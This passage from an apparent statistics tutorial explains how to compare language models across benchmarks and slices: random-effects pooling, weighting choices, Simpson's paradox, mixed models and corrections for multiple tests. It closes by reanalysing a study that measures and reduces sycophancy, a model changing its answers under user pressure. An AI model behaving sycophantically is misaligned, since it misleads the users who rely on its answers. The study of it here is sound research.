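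The average lead of 1 point now has z = 1.83 and p of about 0.07. This p-value is still too low, because the calculation treats τ as known when the evaluator has estimated it from only five effects. The Hartung–Knapp correction replaces the normal curve with a t distribution. When the standard errors are equal, it is the same as an ordinary t-test on the five effects, which gives p = 0.14.

| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
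|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, only these five benchmarks | 0.31 points | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.0014 |
| Errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.03 |
| True effects vary, τ treated as known | 0.55 | −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.07 |
| True effects vary, corrected for having five benchmarks | 0.55 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.14 |

The top and bottom rows can both be correct, because A can be better on average over these five benchmarks even if there is only weak evidence that it would be better on others.

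### Measuring heterogeneity

Heterogeneity is variation in the true effects beyond sampling error. Q tests for it but has little power with few datasets. If τ were 0.7 points, equal to the standard error, Q would be significant in only 31% of comparisons over five benchmarks. With many large datasets, Q is nearly always significant. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pooled 20 studies of sentiment analysis and found a Q of 518,042. Differences between studies accounted for about 71% of the variation and differences within studies for 29%, which left practically nothing to sampling error. The pooled accuracy of 80% is therefore an average over very different studies, and its interval of 75% to 85% doesn't predict the accuracy in a new study.

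I² is the share of the observed variation that sampling error doesn't explain, (Q − (k − 1))/Q for k datasets. It is 67% in the example. I² is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much the effects vary. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of how language models simulate users, pooled one standardised ratio over eight models under three forms of prompt:

| Prompt | τ | I² | p-value for Q | 95% prediction interval |
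|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, one order of clauses | 0.033 | 63% | 0.008 | −0.021 to 0.157 |
| Plain text, reverse order | 0.009 | 15% | 0.31 | 0.025 to 0.085 |
| Structured table | 0.028 | 85% | below 0.0001 | −0.017 to 0.136 |

The structured prompt has a higher I² than the first plain prompt but a lower τ. Its individual estimates are more precise, so sampling error accounts for a smaller share of their spread, which is itself slightly smaller.

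The prediction interval is more useful than either measure because it gives a likely range for the true effect in a new dataset (here, a new model). It combines τ with the standard error of the average. For the first prompt, the average ratio is 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.037 to 0.099), but the prediction interval includes zero. The paper concludes that a new family of models could plausibly show almost no effect. In the running example, the prediction interval for A's lead on a sixth benchmark runs from −2.6 to 4.6 points.

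Datasets can agree on the direction of an effect even when heterogeneity is high. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) pooled correlations between speech measurements and the severity of a speech disorder across eight collections of recordings. I² was 87% to 92%, but all eight correlations had the same sign. This is good evidence for the direction of the relationship, though its strength in a new collection remains uncertain.

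The standard error within each dataset also has to fit the claim. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) treats results in several languages as a hierarchy. Each language's score differs from the overall mean, and within a language the score varies with the test questions and the training run's random seed. The paper therefore combines resampled questions with several seeds.

### Weighting by question or by benchmark

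The choice of weights can decide which model wins. Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and trails by 1 point on another of 9,000, and the models disagree on 15% of the questions in each.

| Weighting | Pooled effect | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question counts equally | B leads by 0.5 points | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Each benchmark counts equally | A leads by 1.5 points | 0.64 | 0.02 |

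Both calculations are correct. Weighting questions equally shows which model would do better on a mixture with nine times as many questions of the second kind, while weighting benchmarks equally gives both kinds the same importance. Inverse-variance weights come close to weighting questions equally, since a benchmark's squared standard error is inversely proportional to its number of questions. Random-effects weights fall between the two, because adding τ² to every squared standard error makes the weights more equal.

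Many benchmarks contain slices of very different sizes, so the largest slices can dominate a total score computed over all items. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) raises this objection to total scores on MMLU, where the subjects with the most questions dominate. Weighting every slice equally instead gives items in small slices too much influence. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, one more solved item adds 10 points to the score of a 10-item group but 0.2 points to that of the largest group, which has 484 items. If every group counts equally, an item in the small group has about 48 times as much influence on the total as an item in the largest group.

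*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 models on summarisation, question answering and topic extraction for the German public sector. It weights datasets equally, so that small datasets built for public administration count as much as large public ones. This makes its estimates less precise. Weighting the datasets by size instead made the confidence intervals 56% to 68% narrower. The number of models that the benchmark couldn't separate from the leader fell from 16 to 4 in question answering and from 7 to 1 in topic extraction.

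Dalerci and colleagues kept equal weights. Size weights would have narrowed the intervals but answered a different question, because the ranking would have depended mostly on public datasets, which are less relevant to German officials and which the models may have seen in training. The groups of tied models are also larger than necessary, because Dalerci and colleagues count two models as tied whenever their 95% intervals overlap. Intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, even before any gain from pairing.

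How tasks are weighted often makes little difference to the ranking of widely separated models. *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 models of genomic data on 100 tasks, once weighting every task equally and once weighting each of 13 categories equally. The two rankings correlated at 0.988. Models with similar scores can still swap places when the correlation is that high. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked only at pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other. It rescored five benchmarks using the questions that least favoured one family over another at equal ability. On four of the benchmarks, more pairs changed order than in matched random selections of questions, although the overall rankings remained stable.

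### How pooling can reverse a result

A more serious error occurs when the two models receive different mixes of slices. Suppose A and B serve live users and people grade 10,000 answers from each, but users happen to send A more hard questions.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 4,050 of 4,500 right (90%) | 4,840 of 5,500 right (88%) |
| Hard questions | 2,750 of 5,500 right (50%) | 2,160 of 4,500 right (48%) |
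| All questions | 6,800 of 10,000 right (68%) | 7,000 of 10,000 right (70%) |

Model A is 2 points better than model B on both easy and hard questions, but the pooled scores put B ahead by 2 points, with p = 0.002. This is Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compute the gap within each slice and then average the gaps, using the same weights for both models. With equal weights, A leads by 2 points, with p = 0.0007. Both results are highly significant but favor different models, so collecting more data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

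Accuracy can't reverse this way when both models answer the same questions and every answer counts, because both totals then use the same mix of questions. The risk returns if the evaluator drops questions on which one model timed out or refused, since those are rarely random.

Other measures can reverse even with identical mixes. Evaluators use AUROC to assess tools that predict errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. In pooled data, many of these pairs contain a wrong answer from one task and a right answer from another. A tool can rank answers perfectly within each task and still have a low pooled AUROC if its scores are higher on one task than on another.

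*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares, in pairs, 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on four tasks. In held-out data, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs, but in 66 of those 239 the other method won under some mix of the tasks. Aligning each method's scores across tasks removed all 66 reversals. The number of reversals also depends on how answers are graded. Of the 62 found in the half of the data used for discovery, only 13 held up in the other half under all three definitions of a correct answer. The paper also compares four scores that predict an image classifier's errors, using four families of image corruption in place of the tasks. One score won in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and in held-out data all 15 leads persisted under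 every mix.

Pooling can also distort correlations. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) looked for statistics that predict when extra computation helps a model with African languages. One candidate's correlation with the benefit was 0.296 in the pooled data but fell to 0.061 after controlling for language, so most of the apparent relationship came from differences between languages. Another candidate's correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127, which means pooling had hidden a negative relationship within languages.

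Opposite effects can also cancel out when results are pooled. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether reducing one kind of bias in a model makes others worse. It found no such effect overall, but in ambiguous contexts it found significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper attributes this to Simpson's paradox, though opposite effects in different contexts could produce the same pattern even if the mix of contexts didn't differ.

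### Mixed models and NIST's results

The mixed models from the previous section can handle pooling and variation in one regression. They have fixed terms for what the evaluator wants to compare, usually the language models, and random terms for things the evaluator regards as a sample, such as questions or languages. Mandujano Reyes shows that with only two language models, the mixed model reduces to Miller's paired test.

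A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) adapts this to right-or-wrong scores. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the regression can't predict an accuracy above 100%. To convert the result back to a percentage, the evaluator averages the predicted probabilities over the estimated spread of difficulties.

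Keller and colleagues tested GLMMs on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The GLMM gave scores for generalised accuracy that were similar to the usual averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. In NIST's published comparison for GPQA-Diamond, the ordinary formula for a simple average gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

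The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and NIST claims it only for well-specified GLMMs. If question difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, or if a question that is hard for one model is easy for another, the narrow interval may be wrong. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The regression also estimates each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to the models' results, so a benchmark's own difficulty labels may be a poor way to divide it into easy and hard slices.

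NIST also used GLMMs to separate variance between questions from variance between answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and the other on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

This affects how an evaluator should spend a budget. A single right-or-wrong answer has the same total variance on both tasks, because this variance depends only on the average score. Suppose answer variance makes up 20% of the total on the table task and 60% on the logic task. Running every question ten times would then cut the variance of the score by 18% on the table task and 54% on the logic task.

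Studies with several languages need more random terms. *DEPART* (2026) compared seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. Its regression has a random term for each combination of model and language, benchmark and language, and benchmark and model. These terms let the regression account for a model being unusually good at, say, Swahili without treating that as evidence about its general ability. There are 378 combinations of model and language alone, so estimating each as a separate fixed quantity would overfit. Random terms pull the poorly measured ones towards zero. *DEPART* leaves out the three-way combination because, with only one score for each model, benchmark and language, the regression couldn't distinguish it from noise.

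### Counting the datasets with an effect

A pooled average doesn't show how many of the datasets have an effect, so researchers often count the datasets with p-values below 0.05. Dror and colleagues show that this count has no guaranteed error rate. If two algorithms are equally good on 100 independent datasets, about five p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance on average, and the probability of at least one is 99.4%. With 23 datasets the probability is still 69%.

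One recommended method is the partial conjunction test, which Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed in 2008. Its null hypothesis is that model A is better than model B on fewer than u of N datasets, so rejecting it supports the claim that A is better on at least u. Setting u to 1 tests whether A is better on at least one dataset, as Fisher's and Stouffer's methods do, and setting u to N tests whether A is better on all of them.

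The test discards the u − 1 smallest p-values and checks whether the rest still contain evidence of an effect. If A were better on only u − 1 datasets, those could account for the smallest p-values, and what remained would look like chance. With the p-values in ascending order, the two forms are:

- Bonferroni form: multiply the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1.
- Fisher form: apply Fisher's method to the N − u + 1 largest p-values.

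The evaluator starts at u = 1 and stops at the first p-value above 0.05. The last u that passed is a lower bound on the number of datasets with an effect, and the probability that this bound is too high is at most 5%.

Take six datasets with one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.2.

| A is better on at least | Bonferroni form | Fisher form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset | 6 × 0.001 = 0.006 | 0.000002 |
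| 2 | 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 4 × 0.012 = 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 3 × 0.03 = 0.090 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 2 × 0.06 = 0.120 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.200 | 0.200 |

The Bonferroni form supports the conclusion that the effect holds in at least three datasets, and the Fisher form supports at least four. The Fisher form requires independent datasets, but the Bonferroni form is valid under any dependence between them. Neither form shows that the effect is absent from the remaining datasets.

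The Fisher form can find effects that a simple count misses. On the five benchmarks from the start of this section, no p-value is below 0.05, so the simple count is zero. The Fisher form, applied to the one-sided p-values of 0.077, gives 0.036 at u = 4 and 0.077 at u = 5. At the 0.05 level, we can therefore conclude that A is better on at least four of the five benchmarks, but not on all five. With the Bonferroni form, we can't conclude that A is better on even one.

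Dror and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 datasets with no effect on any of them. When the datasets were independent, the simple count was too high in 96.3% of simulations, the Fisher form in 2.1% and the Bonferroni form in 0.1%. The exact probabilities are higher, at 99.4%, 5.0% and 4.9%, but in both sets of figures the simple count is too high far more often than the other two. When two thirds of the datasets were correlated, the Fisher form was too high in 23.4% of simulations and the Bonferroni form in 4.6%.

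### Results on four language tasks

Dror and colleagues then reanalysed published comparisons on four tasks. The table shows each method's count of datasets with an effect, at the 0.05 level.

| Task | Datasets | p below 0.05 | Bonferroni form | Fisher form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentences, Mate against SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing sentences, Mate against Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
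| Tagging parts of speech | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Classifying sentiment | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Judging word similarity | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

In a comparison of two parsers, Mate beat Redshift on all seven genres of text, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Only two p-values were below 0.05, but four of the others were between 0.08 and 0.10, which would be unlikely if there were no effect on any of those four genres. The genres are separate collections of text, so the Fisher form is valid, and it supports an effect on at least five of them.

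The Fisher form isn't valid for sentiment or word similarity, because each sentiment test set is used in three of the twelve comparisons and one of the word lists is the union of two others. Dror and colleagues use the Bonferroni form for both. Ten of the sentiment results are significant, but the Bonferroni form supports a count of only six.

Dror and colleagues report that a tagger called MIMICK outperforms its rival in at least 16 of 23 languages, but their table shows MIMICK with the higher accuracy in only 13. The rival is more accurate in seven of the 11 languages with p-values below 0.05. The p-values appear to be two-sided, so they test whether the taggers differ, not whether MIMICK is better. Converting them to one-sided p-values (p/2 where MIMICK leads, 1 − p/2 elsewhere) lowers the Bonferroni bound from 6 languages to 3 and the Fisher bound from 16 to 4. The original figures are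 still reasonable lower bounds on the number of languages in which the two taggers differ.

Dror and colleagues recommend counting for datasets that are truly different, such as separate languages or domains. They consider a single overall test more appropriate when the datasets could just as well form one dataset. To say which datasets show an effect, an evaluator needs a correction for multiple tests, which the next section explains.

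### Low power with small effects

Partial conjunction tests are often too conservative. *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (Liang, Zhang and Janson, 2024) attributes this to the tests being designed to limit the error rate in the worst case. With two datasets and u = 2, both p-values must be below 0.05. If neither dataset has an effect, this happens only 0.25% of the time (0.05²). The error rate reaches the intended 5% only if one dataset has no effect and the other has an overwhelming one.

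This caution reduces power most when effects are weak. If A is better on both benchmarks and each test has 52% power, the chance of confirming both effects is only 27%. Liang and colleagues propose a conditional test that evaluates the weaker results given the strength of the stronger ones. A second p-value of 0.06 is stronger evidence of a second effect when the first is 0.05 than when the first is 0.000001, because only the latter pair looks like one large effect and one lucky draw. In their simulations, the conditional test almost always had more power than the standard ones, especially when effects were weak. It requires independent datasets and test statistics that are close to normally distributed, so it suits separate benchmarks of several hundred questions or more, but not translations of the same questions.

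## Corrections for testing many slices

Suppose A and B are equally good on each of ten independent slices, and a difference counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no significant difference, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one slice shows a false positive.

Correlation between slices lowers this chance but makes false positives cluster. If the ten slices were perfect copies of one another, an evaluator would see false positives only 5% of the time, but would see ten at once. The average is half a false positive per evaluation whether the slices are independent or identical.

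### Two error rates

Corrections control false positives across a family of tests, such as the ten slices here. (The next section covers how to choose the family.) They control one of two error rates:

- The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family.
- The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The share counts as zero if nothing is significant.

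A claim about a named slice, such as "B is worse than A in Swahili", needs control of the family-wise error rate, because readers will act on that one result. Controlling the false discovery rate is suited to screening for slices that need further testing. For example, a developer who plans to write new questions for every flagged slice can tolerate a few false leads, and a stricter method would miss more of the real problems.

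If no slice has an effect, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one false positive. The two rates differ when some effects are real. Suppose 50 of 100 independent slices have effects too large to miss and the other 50 have none. A standard method that keeps the false discovery rate below 5% will then produce at least one false positive about 73% of the time, but one or two false positives are a small share of more than 50 significant results.

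### Bonferroni and Holm

Both methods control the family-wise error rate. For m tests and an intended rate of α (usually 0.05), the Bonferroni correction takes two steps.

1. Divide α by m.
2. Declare a slice significant if its p-value is at or below α/m.

Each unaffected slice now has at most an α/m chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most α. This bound holds no matter how the slices are correlated.

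Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979 that makes no further assumptions.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. Every slice before that point is significant.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below α because it loosens the cut-off only after a slice has passed. If six of ten slices have no effect, at most four can pass correctly before the first false positive, so the cut-off is then no looser than α/6. Each of the six has at most an α/6 chance of a p-value that low, so the chance that any of them passes is at most α.

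Holm's method detects every effect that Bonferroni detects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni has little advantage except simplicity. Holm's method uses the same cut-offs as the Bonferroni form of the partial conjunction test, but it also identifies which slices have significant effects.

### Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the usual method for the false discovery rate in 1995.

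1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a cut-off of k × α/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cut-off.
4. Declare that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value significant.

Holm works upwards from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its cut-off. This method finds the largest p-value that passes its cut-off and counts every smaller one as significant too, even those above their own cut-offs.

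The guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher p-value on an unaffected slice must not make lower p-values elsewhere more likely. Slices with separate questions are usually independent, and translations of the same questions are usually positively correlated. Leaderboards can violate the condition. If the questions happen to suit model B, they lower A's score relative to B's and raise B's score relative to C's, so the two gaps are negatively correlated.

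Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a version in 2001 that is valid under any dependence. It follows the same steps but divides every cut-off by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and about 5.7 for 166.

### Ten slices and five answers

Suppose the ten slices give p-values of 0.002, 0.0052, 0.009, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.12, 0.31, 0.55 and 0.83. The table shows the cut-off for each of the six smallest p-values under each method, in bold where the slice is significant. The other four slices are not significant under any method.

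| p-value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | **0.05** | **0.005** | **0.0050** | **0.005** | 0.0017 |
| 0.0052 | **0.05** | 0.005 | **0.0056** | **0.010** | 0.0034 |
| 0.009 | **0.05** | 0.005 | 0.0063 | **0.015** | 0.0051 |
| 0.018 | **0.05** | 0.005 | 0.0071 | **0.020** | 0.0068 |
| 0.024 | **0.05** | 0.005 | 0.0083 | **0.025** | 0.0085 |
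| 0.041 | **0.05** | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| **Significant slices** | **6** | **1** | **2** | **5** | **0** |

Bonferroni and Holm give different results only for the slice with a p-value of 0.0052. This is above Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.005 for ten tests, so the slice is not significant under that correction. It is significant under Holm, which uses the cut-off for nine tests, about 0.0056, once the slice with the smallest p-value has passed.

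Benjamini–Hochberg finds five because it allows more false positives when more slices are declared significant. The slice with p = 0.024 passes only because four others have smaller p-values. If it had the only small p-value among the ten, its cut-off would be 0.005 and it would fail.

Benjamini–Yekutieli finds no slices here, while Bonferroni finds one despite controlling a stricter error rate. This happens because Benjamini–Yekutieli protects against every possible form of dependence, which makes its first cut-off about a third of Bonferroni's. With ten tests, its cut-offs are looser than Bonferroni's only from the third-smallest p-value onwards, so it can find more slices than Bonferroni only when several p-values are small. Any method that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate, so an evaluator with ten slices and unknown dependence can use Holm for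 a screen too. Here, Holm finds two slices.

Six p-values below 0.05 out of ten would be extremely unlikely if the slices were independent and none had an effect, so several of these effects are probably real. The five answers differ, despite using the same data, because the methods require different amounts of evidence before declaring an effect in a particular slice.

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the evaluator compares with 0.05 directly. Holm's adjusted values for the first three slices are 10 × 0.002 = 0.020, 9 × 0.0052 = 0.047 and 8 × 0.009 = 0.072. If a product is smaller than the previous adjusted value, Holm's method uses the previous value instead, so a larger p-value never gets a smaller adjusted value.

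Chandrahas used Holm's correction to test all 36 pairs of nine models with published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065 because Holm's method carried one value forward to the other two, so the shared value doesn't mean that the evidence was equally strong.

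The result here depends on which error rate is controlled. An ordinary unpaired z-test on the published scores gives p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps. These are the largest of the 36 p-values, so their Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs are between 0.047 and 0.05, and every pair counts as significantly different. Both results come from unpaired tests because only total scores were public.

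### A permutation test on the largest statistic

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid under any correlation between slices because they are designed for the worst case. If A and B answer the same 250 problems in ten languages, for example, the results may be strongly correlated across languages. The ten tests then provide fewer than ten separate chances of a false positive, and a permutation test can measure how many fewer from the data.

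1. For each language, divide the gap between A and B by its standard error and ignore the sign.
2. For each problem, toss a coin. On heads, swap A's and B's results on that problem in all ten languages at once.
3. Recalculate the ten statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. A language's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest statistic was at least as large as that language's real one. The real arrangement counts as one of the shuffles.

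If one language's statistic would be unusual even as the largest of ten, choosing that language from the ten can't explain the result. Swapping all the languages together preserves their correlation, so the test needs no assumption about how strong the correlation is. It does assume that, where there is no effect, swapping the two models' results on a problem leaves the distribution of results unchanged. If problems are clustered, the evaluator has to swap the models' results for each whole cluster together.

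This test needs the results for each question, so the ten p-values above aren't enough to run it. But if the statistics follow a normal distribution and every pair of slices has the same correlation, we can calculate what the cut-off would be.

| Correlation between slices | Cut-off for a single p-value | Significant slices out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0051 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0065 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 3 |

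The gain over Bonferroni is small unless the correlation is high. Slices made of different questions usually have little correlation, so the test is most useful for translations, paraphrases and several metrics computed on the same answers.

If the slice with the largest statistic is significant, a step-down version removes it and repeats the test on the remaining slices, much as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed this approach using permutations, and Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a related method that also works with the bootstrap.

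The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 shuffles, the minimum is 1/1,000 by Chandrahas's formula. This is small enough for a test on the largest statistic, which already corrects for multiple slices. But if each of 100 slices has its own permutation test, a Bonferroni correction raises even the smallest possible p-value to 0.1. In Chandrahas's results, every significant pair of neighbours has an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, or 36 × 0.0001, although the gaps range from 1.5 to 6.2 points. The number of shuffles sets this value, so it greatly understates the evidence for the larger gaps.

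### What correction costs

A stricter cut-off needs either a larger effect or more questions. For 40 comparisons, Bonferroni raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. Reaching 80% power takes another 0.84, so the number of questions rises by a factor of

(3.23 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.1

The table applies the formula to the running example, where a single test needs about 2,900 questions to detect a 2-point effect. The last column shows the power that remains if the evaluator corrects for multiple tests but doesn't add questions.

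| Tests in the family | Questions multiplied by | Questions per test for a 2-point effect | Power with 2,900 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,900 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1 | 6,200 | 34% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 7,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9,000 | 10% |

The number of questions needed per test grows slowly as you correct for more tests, and less than doubles between 10 tests and 1,000. Dividing a benchmark into slices adds far more, because each slice needs its own questions. Detecting a 2-point effect in each of ten separate slices takes about 29,000 questions in total without correction and 50,000 with it.

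When Kotawala applied the factor of 2.1 to the 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the number of unresolved pairs rose from 11 to 14. Two of the three added pairs had gaps of 2 to 5 points, and the third had a gap of more than 5. Holm's correction never needs more questions than Bonferroni's, so its factor is at most 2.1. Benjamini–Hochberg has no fixed factor because its cut-off depends on the other p-values. In these comparisons, it left every gap above 5 points significant.

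On MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved pairs stayed at four after correcting for the nine pairs of neighbouring models. Kotawala reports that it also stays at four after correcting for all 45 possible pairs among the ten models, which multiplies the required number of questions by 2.14. But the published figures imply five, because the comparison between the fifth and sixth models needs 5,786 questions before correction and about 12,400 after it, slightly more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

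Confidence intervals need the same correction, because checking whether each of ten slice intervals excludes zero amounts to running ten tests. For a slice of 200 questions with 15% discordant pairs, the usual 95% interval is about ±5.4 points. For a 95% chance that all ten intervals contain their true effects, each has to be widened to about ±7.7 points.

### Simulated error rates and power

In September 2026, Arawjo published simulations of these corrections for a software package called evalstats. Each simulation compares 3, 5, 10 or 20 systems on the same items and corrects for all the pairwise comparisons. Sample sizes range from 15 to 1,000 items, with 500 simulations for each combination of settings. The family-wise error rates appear to come from simulations in which all the systems were equally good. Power is the share of simulations in which the best system differed significantly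 from every other system, averaged over the sample sizes.

| Method | Error rate, 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Power, right-or-wrong scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
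| Westfall–Young | 1.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 22.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 26.0% | 45.5% |

The error rates in the table are for right-or-wrong scores. Bonferroni and Holm have the same rates because Holm's first step is the Bonferroni test, and when no effect exists, any significant result at that step is already an error. Their rates are very low on small samples partly because Arawjo used the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which rarely reaches a strict cut-off with only a few discordant pairs.

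Benjamini–Hochberg has the highest power. Its error rate is almost as low as Holm's, but that rate comes from simulations with no effects anywhere, where the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are the same. These simulations can't show the extra false positives that the method allows when some effects are real. Arawjo includes it for reference only.

Juliet Shaffer's method improves on Holm's when several systems are compared in pairs. If systems A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so the two remaining null hypotheses can't both be true. With three systems, Holm's method multiplies the sorted p-values by 3, 2 and 1, and Shaffer's by 3, 1 and 1. The two methods are the same for one pair of models tested on many slices, because a difference between the models on Swahili doesn't determine whether they differ on Thai.

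Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. Romano–Wolf's error rate is closer to the intended 5%, but the published averages don't show that it has more power than Shaffer. On samples from real benchmarks, Shaffer had slightly more power (15.1% against 14.3%), and Romano–Wolf's error rate reached 7.8% with ten items.

Arawjo also makes an exception for when any system has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, such as harmful responses. The evaluator should then use Shaffer for every comparison, because Romano–Wolf can produce too many false positives. This matters for safety evaluations, where a system that fails on 0.5% of 500 prompts has only two or three failures.

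For simultaneous confidence intervals, the simulations favoured the Šidák correction, which uses a slightly looser cut-off than Bonferroni (0.00512 instead of 0.005 for ten tests). For every type of score and sample size, the Šidák intervals together contained all the true differences at least 95% of the time on average, though this fell to 89.7% in the worst single setting. A bootstrap version of the test on the largest statistic did much worse on small samples, where its intervals contained all the true differences only 78% of the time with 15 right-or-wrong items.

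These results concern many systems on one set of items. When an evaluator compares two models on slices with separate questions, there is little correlation for Romano–Wolf to use, so Holm is a reasonable default.

### A paper with 166 tests

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. Their method rewards an answer for being more common among the model's responses than the model predicted in those responses, so it needs no answer key. They trained five small open models in 26 runs and compared each model before and after training. On a test of 100 true-or-false questions, the main model changed its answer under user pressure 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

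Mytsyk and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 5% to all 166 tests in their paper, including those in the appendices, and 77 survived. The largest surviving p-value was 0.0228, and the cut-off at that rank is 77 × 0.05/166 = 0.0232. They argue that positive dependence is plausible because tests within a run share questions and a starting model.

If the assumption holds, the expected share of false positives among the significant results is at most 5%. As they note, this doesn't identify which of the 77 are false. The weakest results are more likely to be false than the strongest, so the 5% limit doesn't mean that each result has a 95% chance of being real. Suppose 60 of the 77 had p-values below 0.001, the other 17 had p-values between 0.001 and 0.0228, and none of the 89 non-significant tests had a true effect. We would then expect about two false positives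 among the 17, or 11% of that group, and only 0.09 among the 60. The expected share across all 77 would still be well below 5%.

The 5% limit is also an average over imaginary repetitions of the whole study. All the tests on one starting model use the same measurement of that model before training. If the 100 questions happened to make it look unusually sycophantic, every later version would appear to have improved. Such a study therefore tends to have either no false positives or many, and a reader can't tell from the 5% limit which happened.

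A claim about one of the results needs stronger evidence. A one-sided, unpaired test like the paper's, recalculated from the published percentages, gives p ≈ 0.00004 for the fall in sycophancy and p ≈ 0.004 for the rise in accuracy. After a Bonferroni correction for 166 tests, these become 0.007 and 0.59. The fall in sycophancy would therefore remain significant under family-wise control, but the rise in accuracy wouldn't, even with Holm's method. A paired test might give a smaller p-value.

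Correction also can't show whether a real change is an improvement. In one run, Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the part of the reward that keeps the model's predictions accurate. The rate of changed answers fell by 24 points under one of the two prompts, and this result survived correction. But the model had collapsed into giving almost every question the same answer, so it rarely switched, and its accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points. Mytsyk and colleagues mark the result as a collapse, but the loss of accuracy has no significance mark because every test was one-sided and could detect only improvement. The 89 tests that didn't survive correction may therefore include serious deteriorations as well as null results.

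Mytsyk and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so even the corrected results leave out the variation between training runs.

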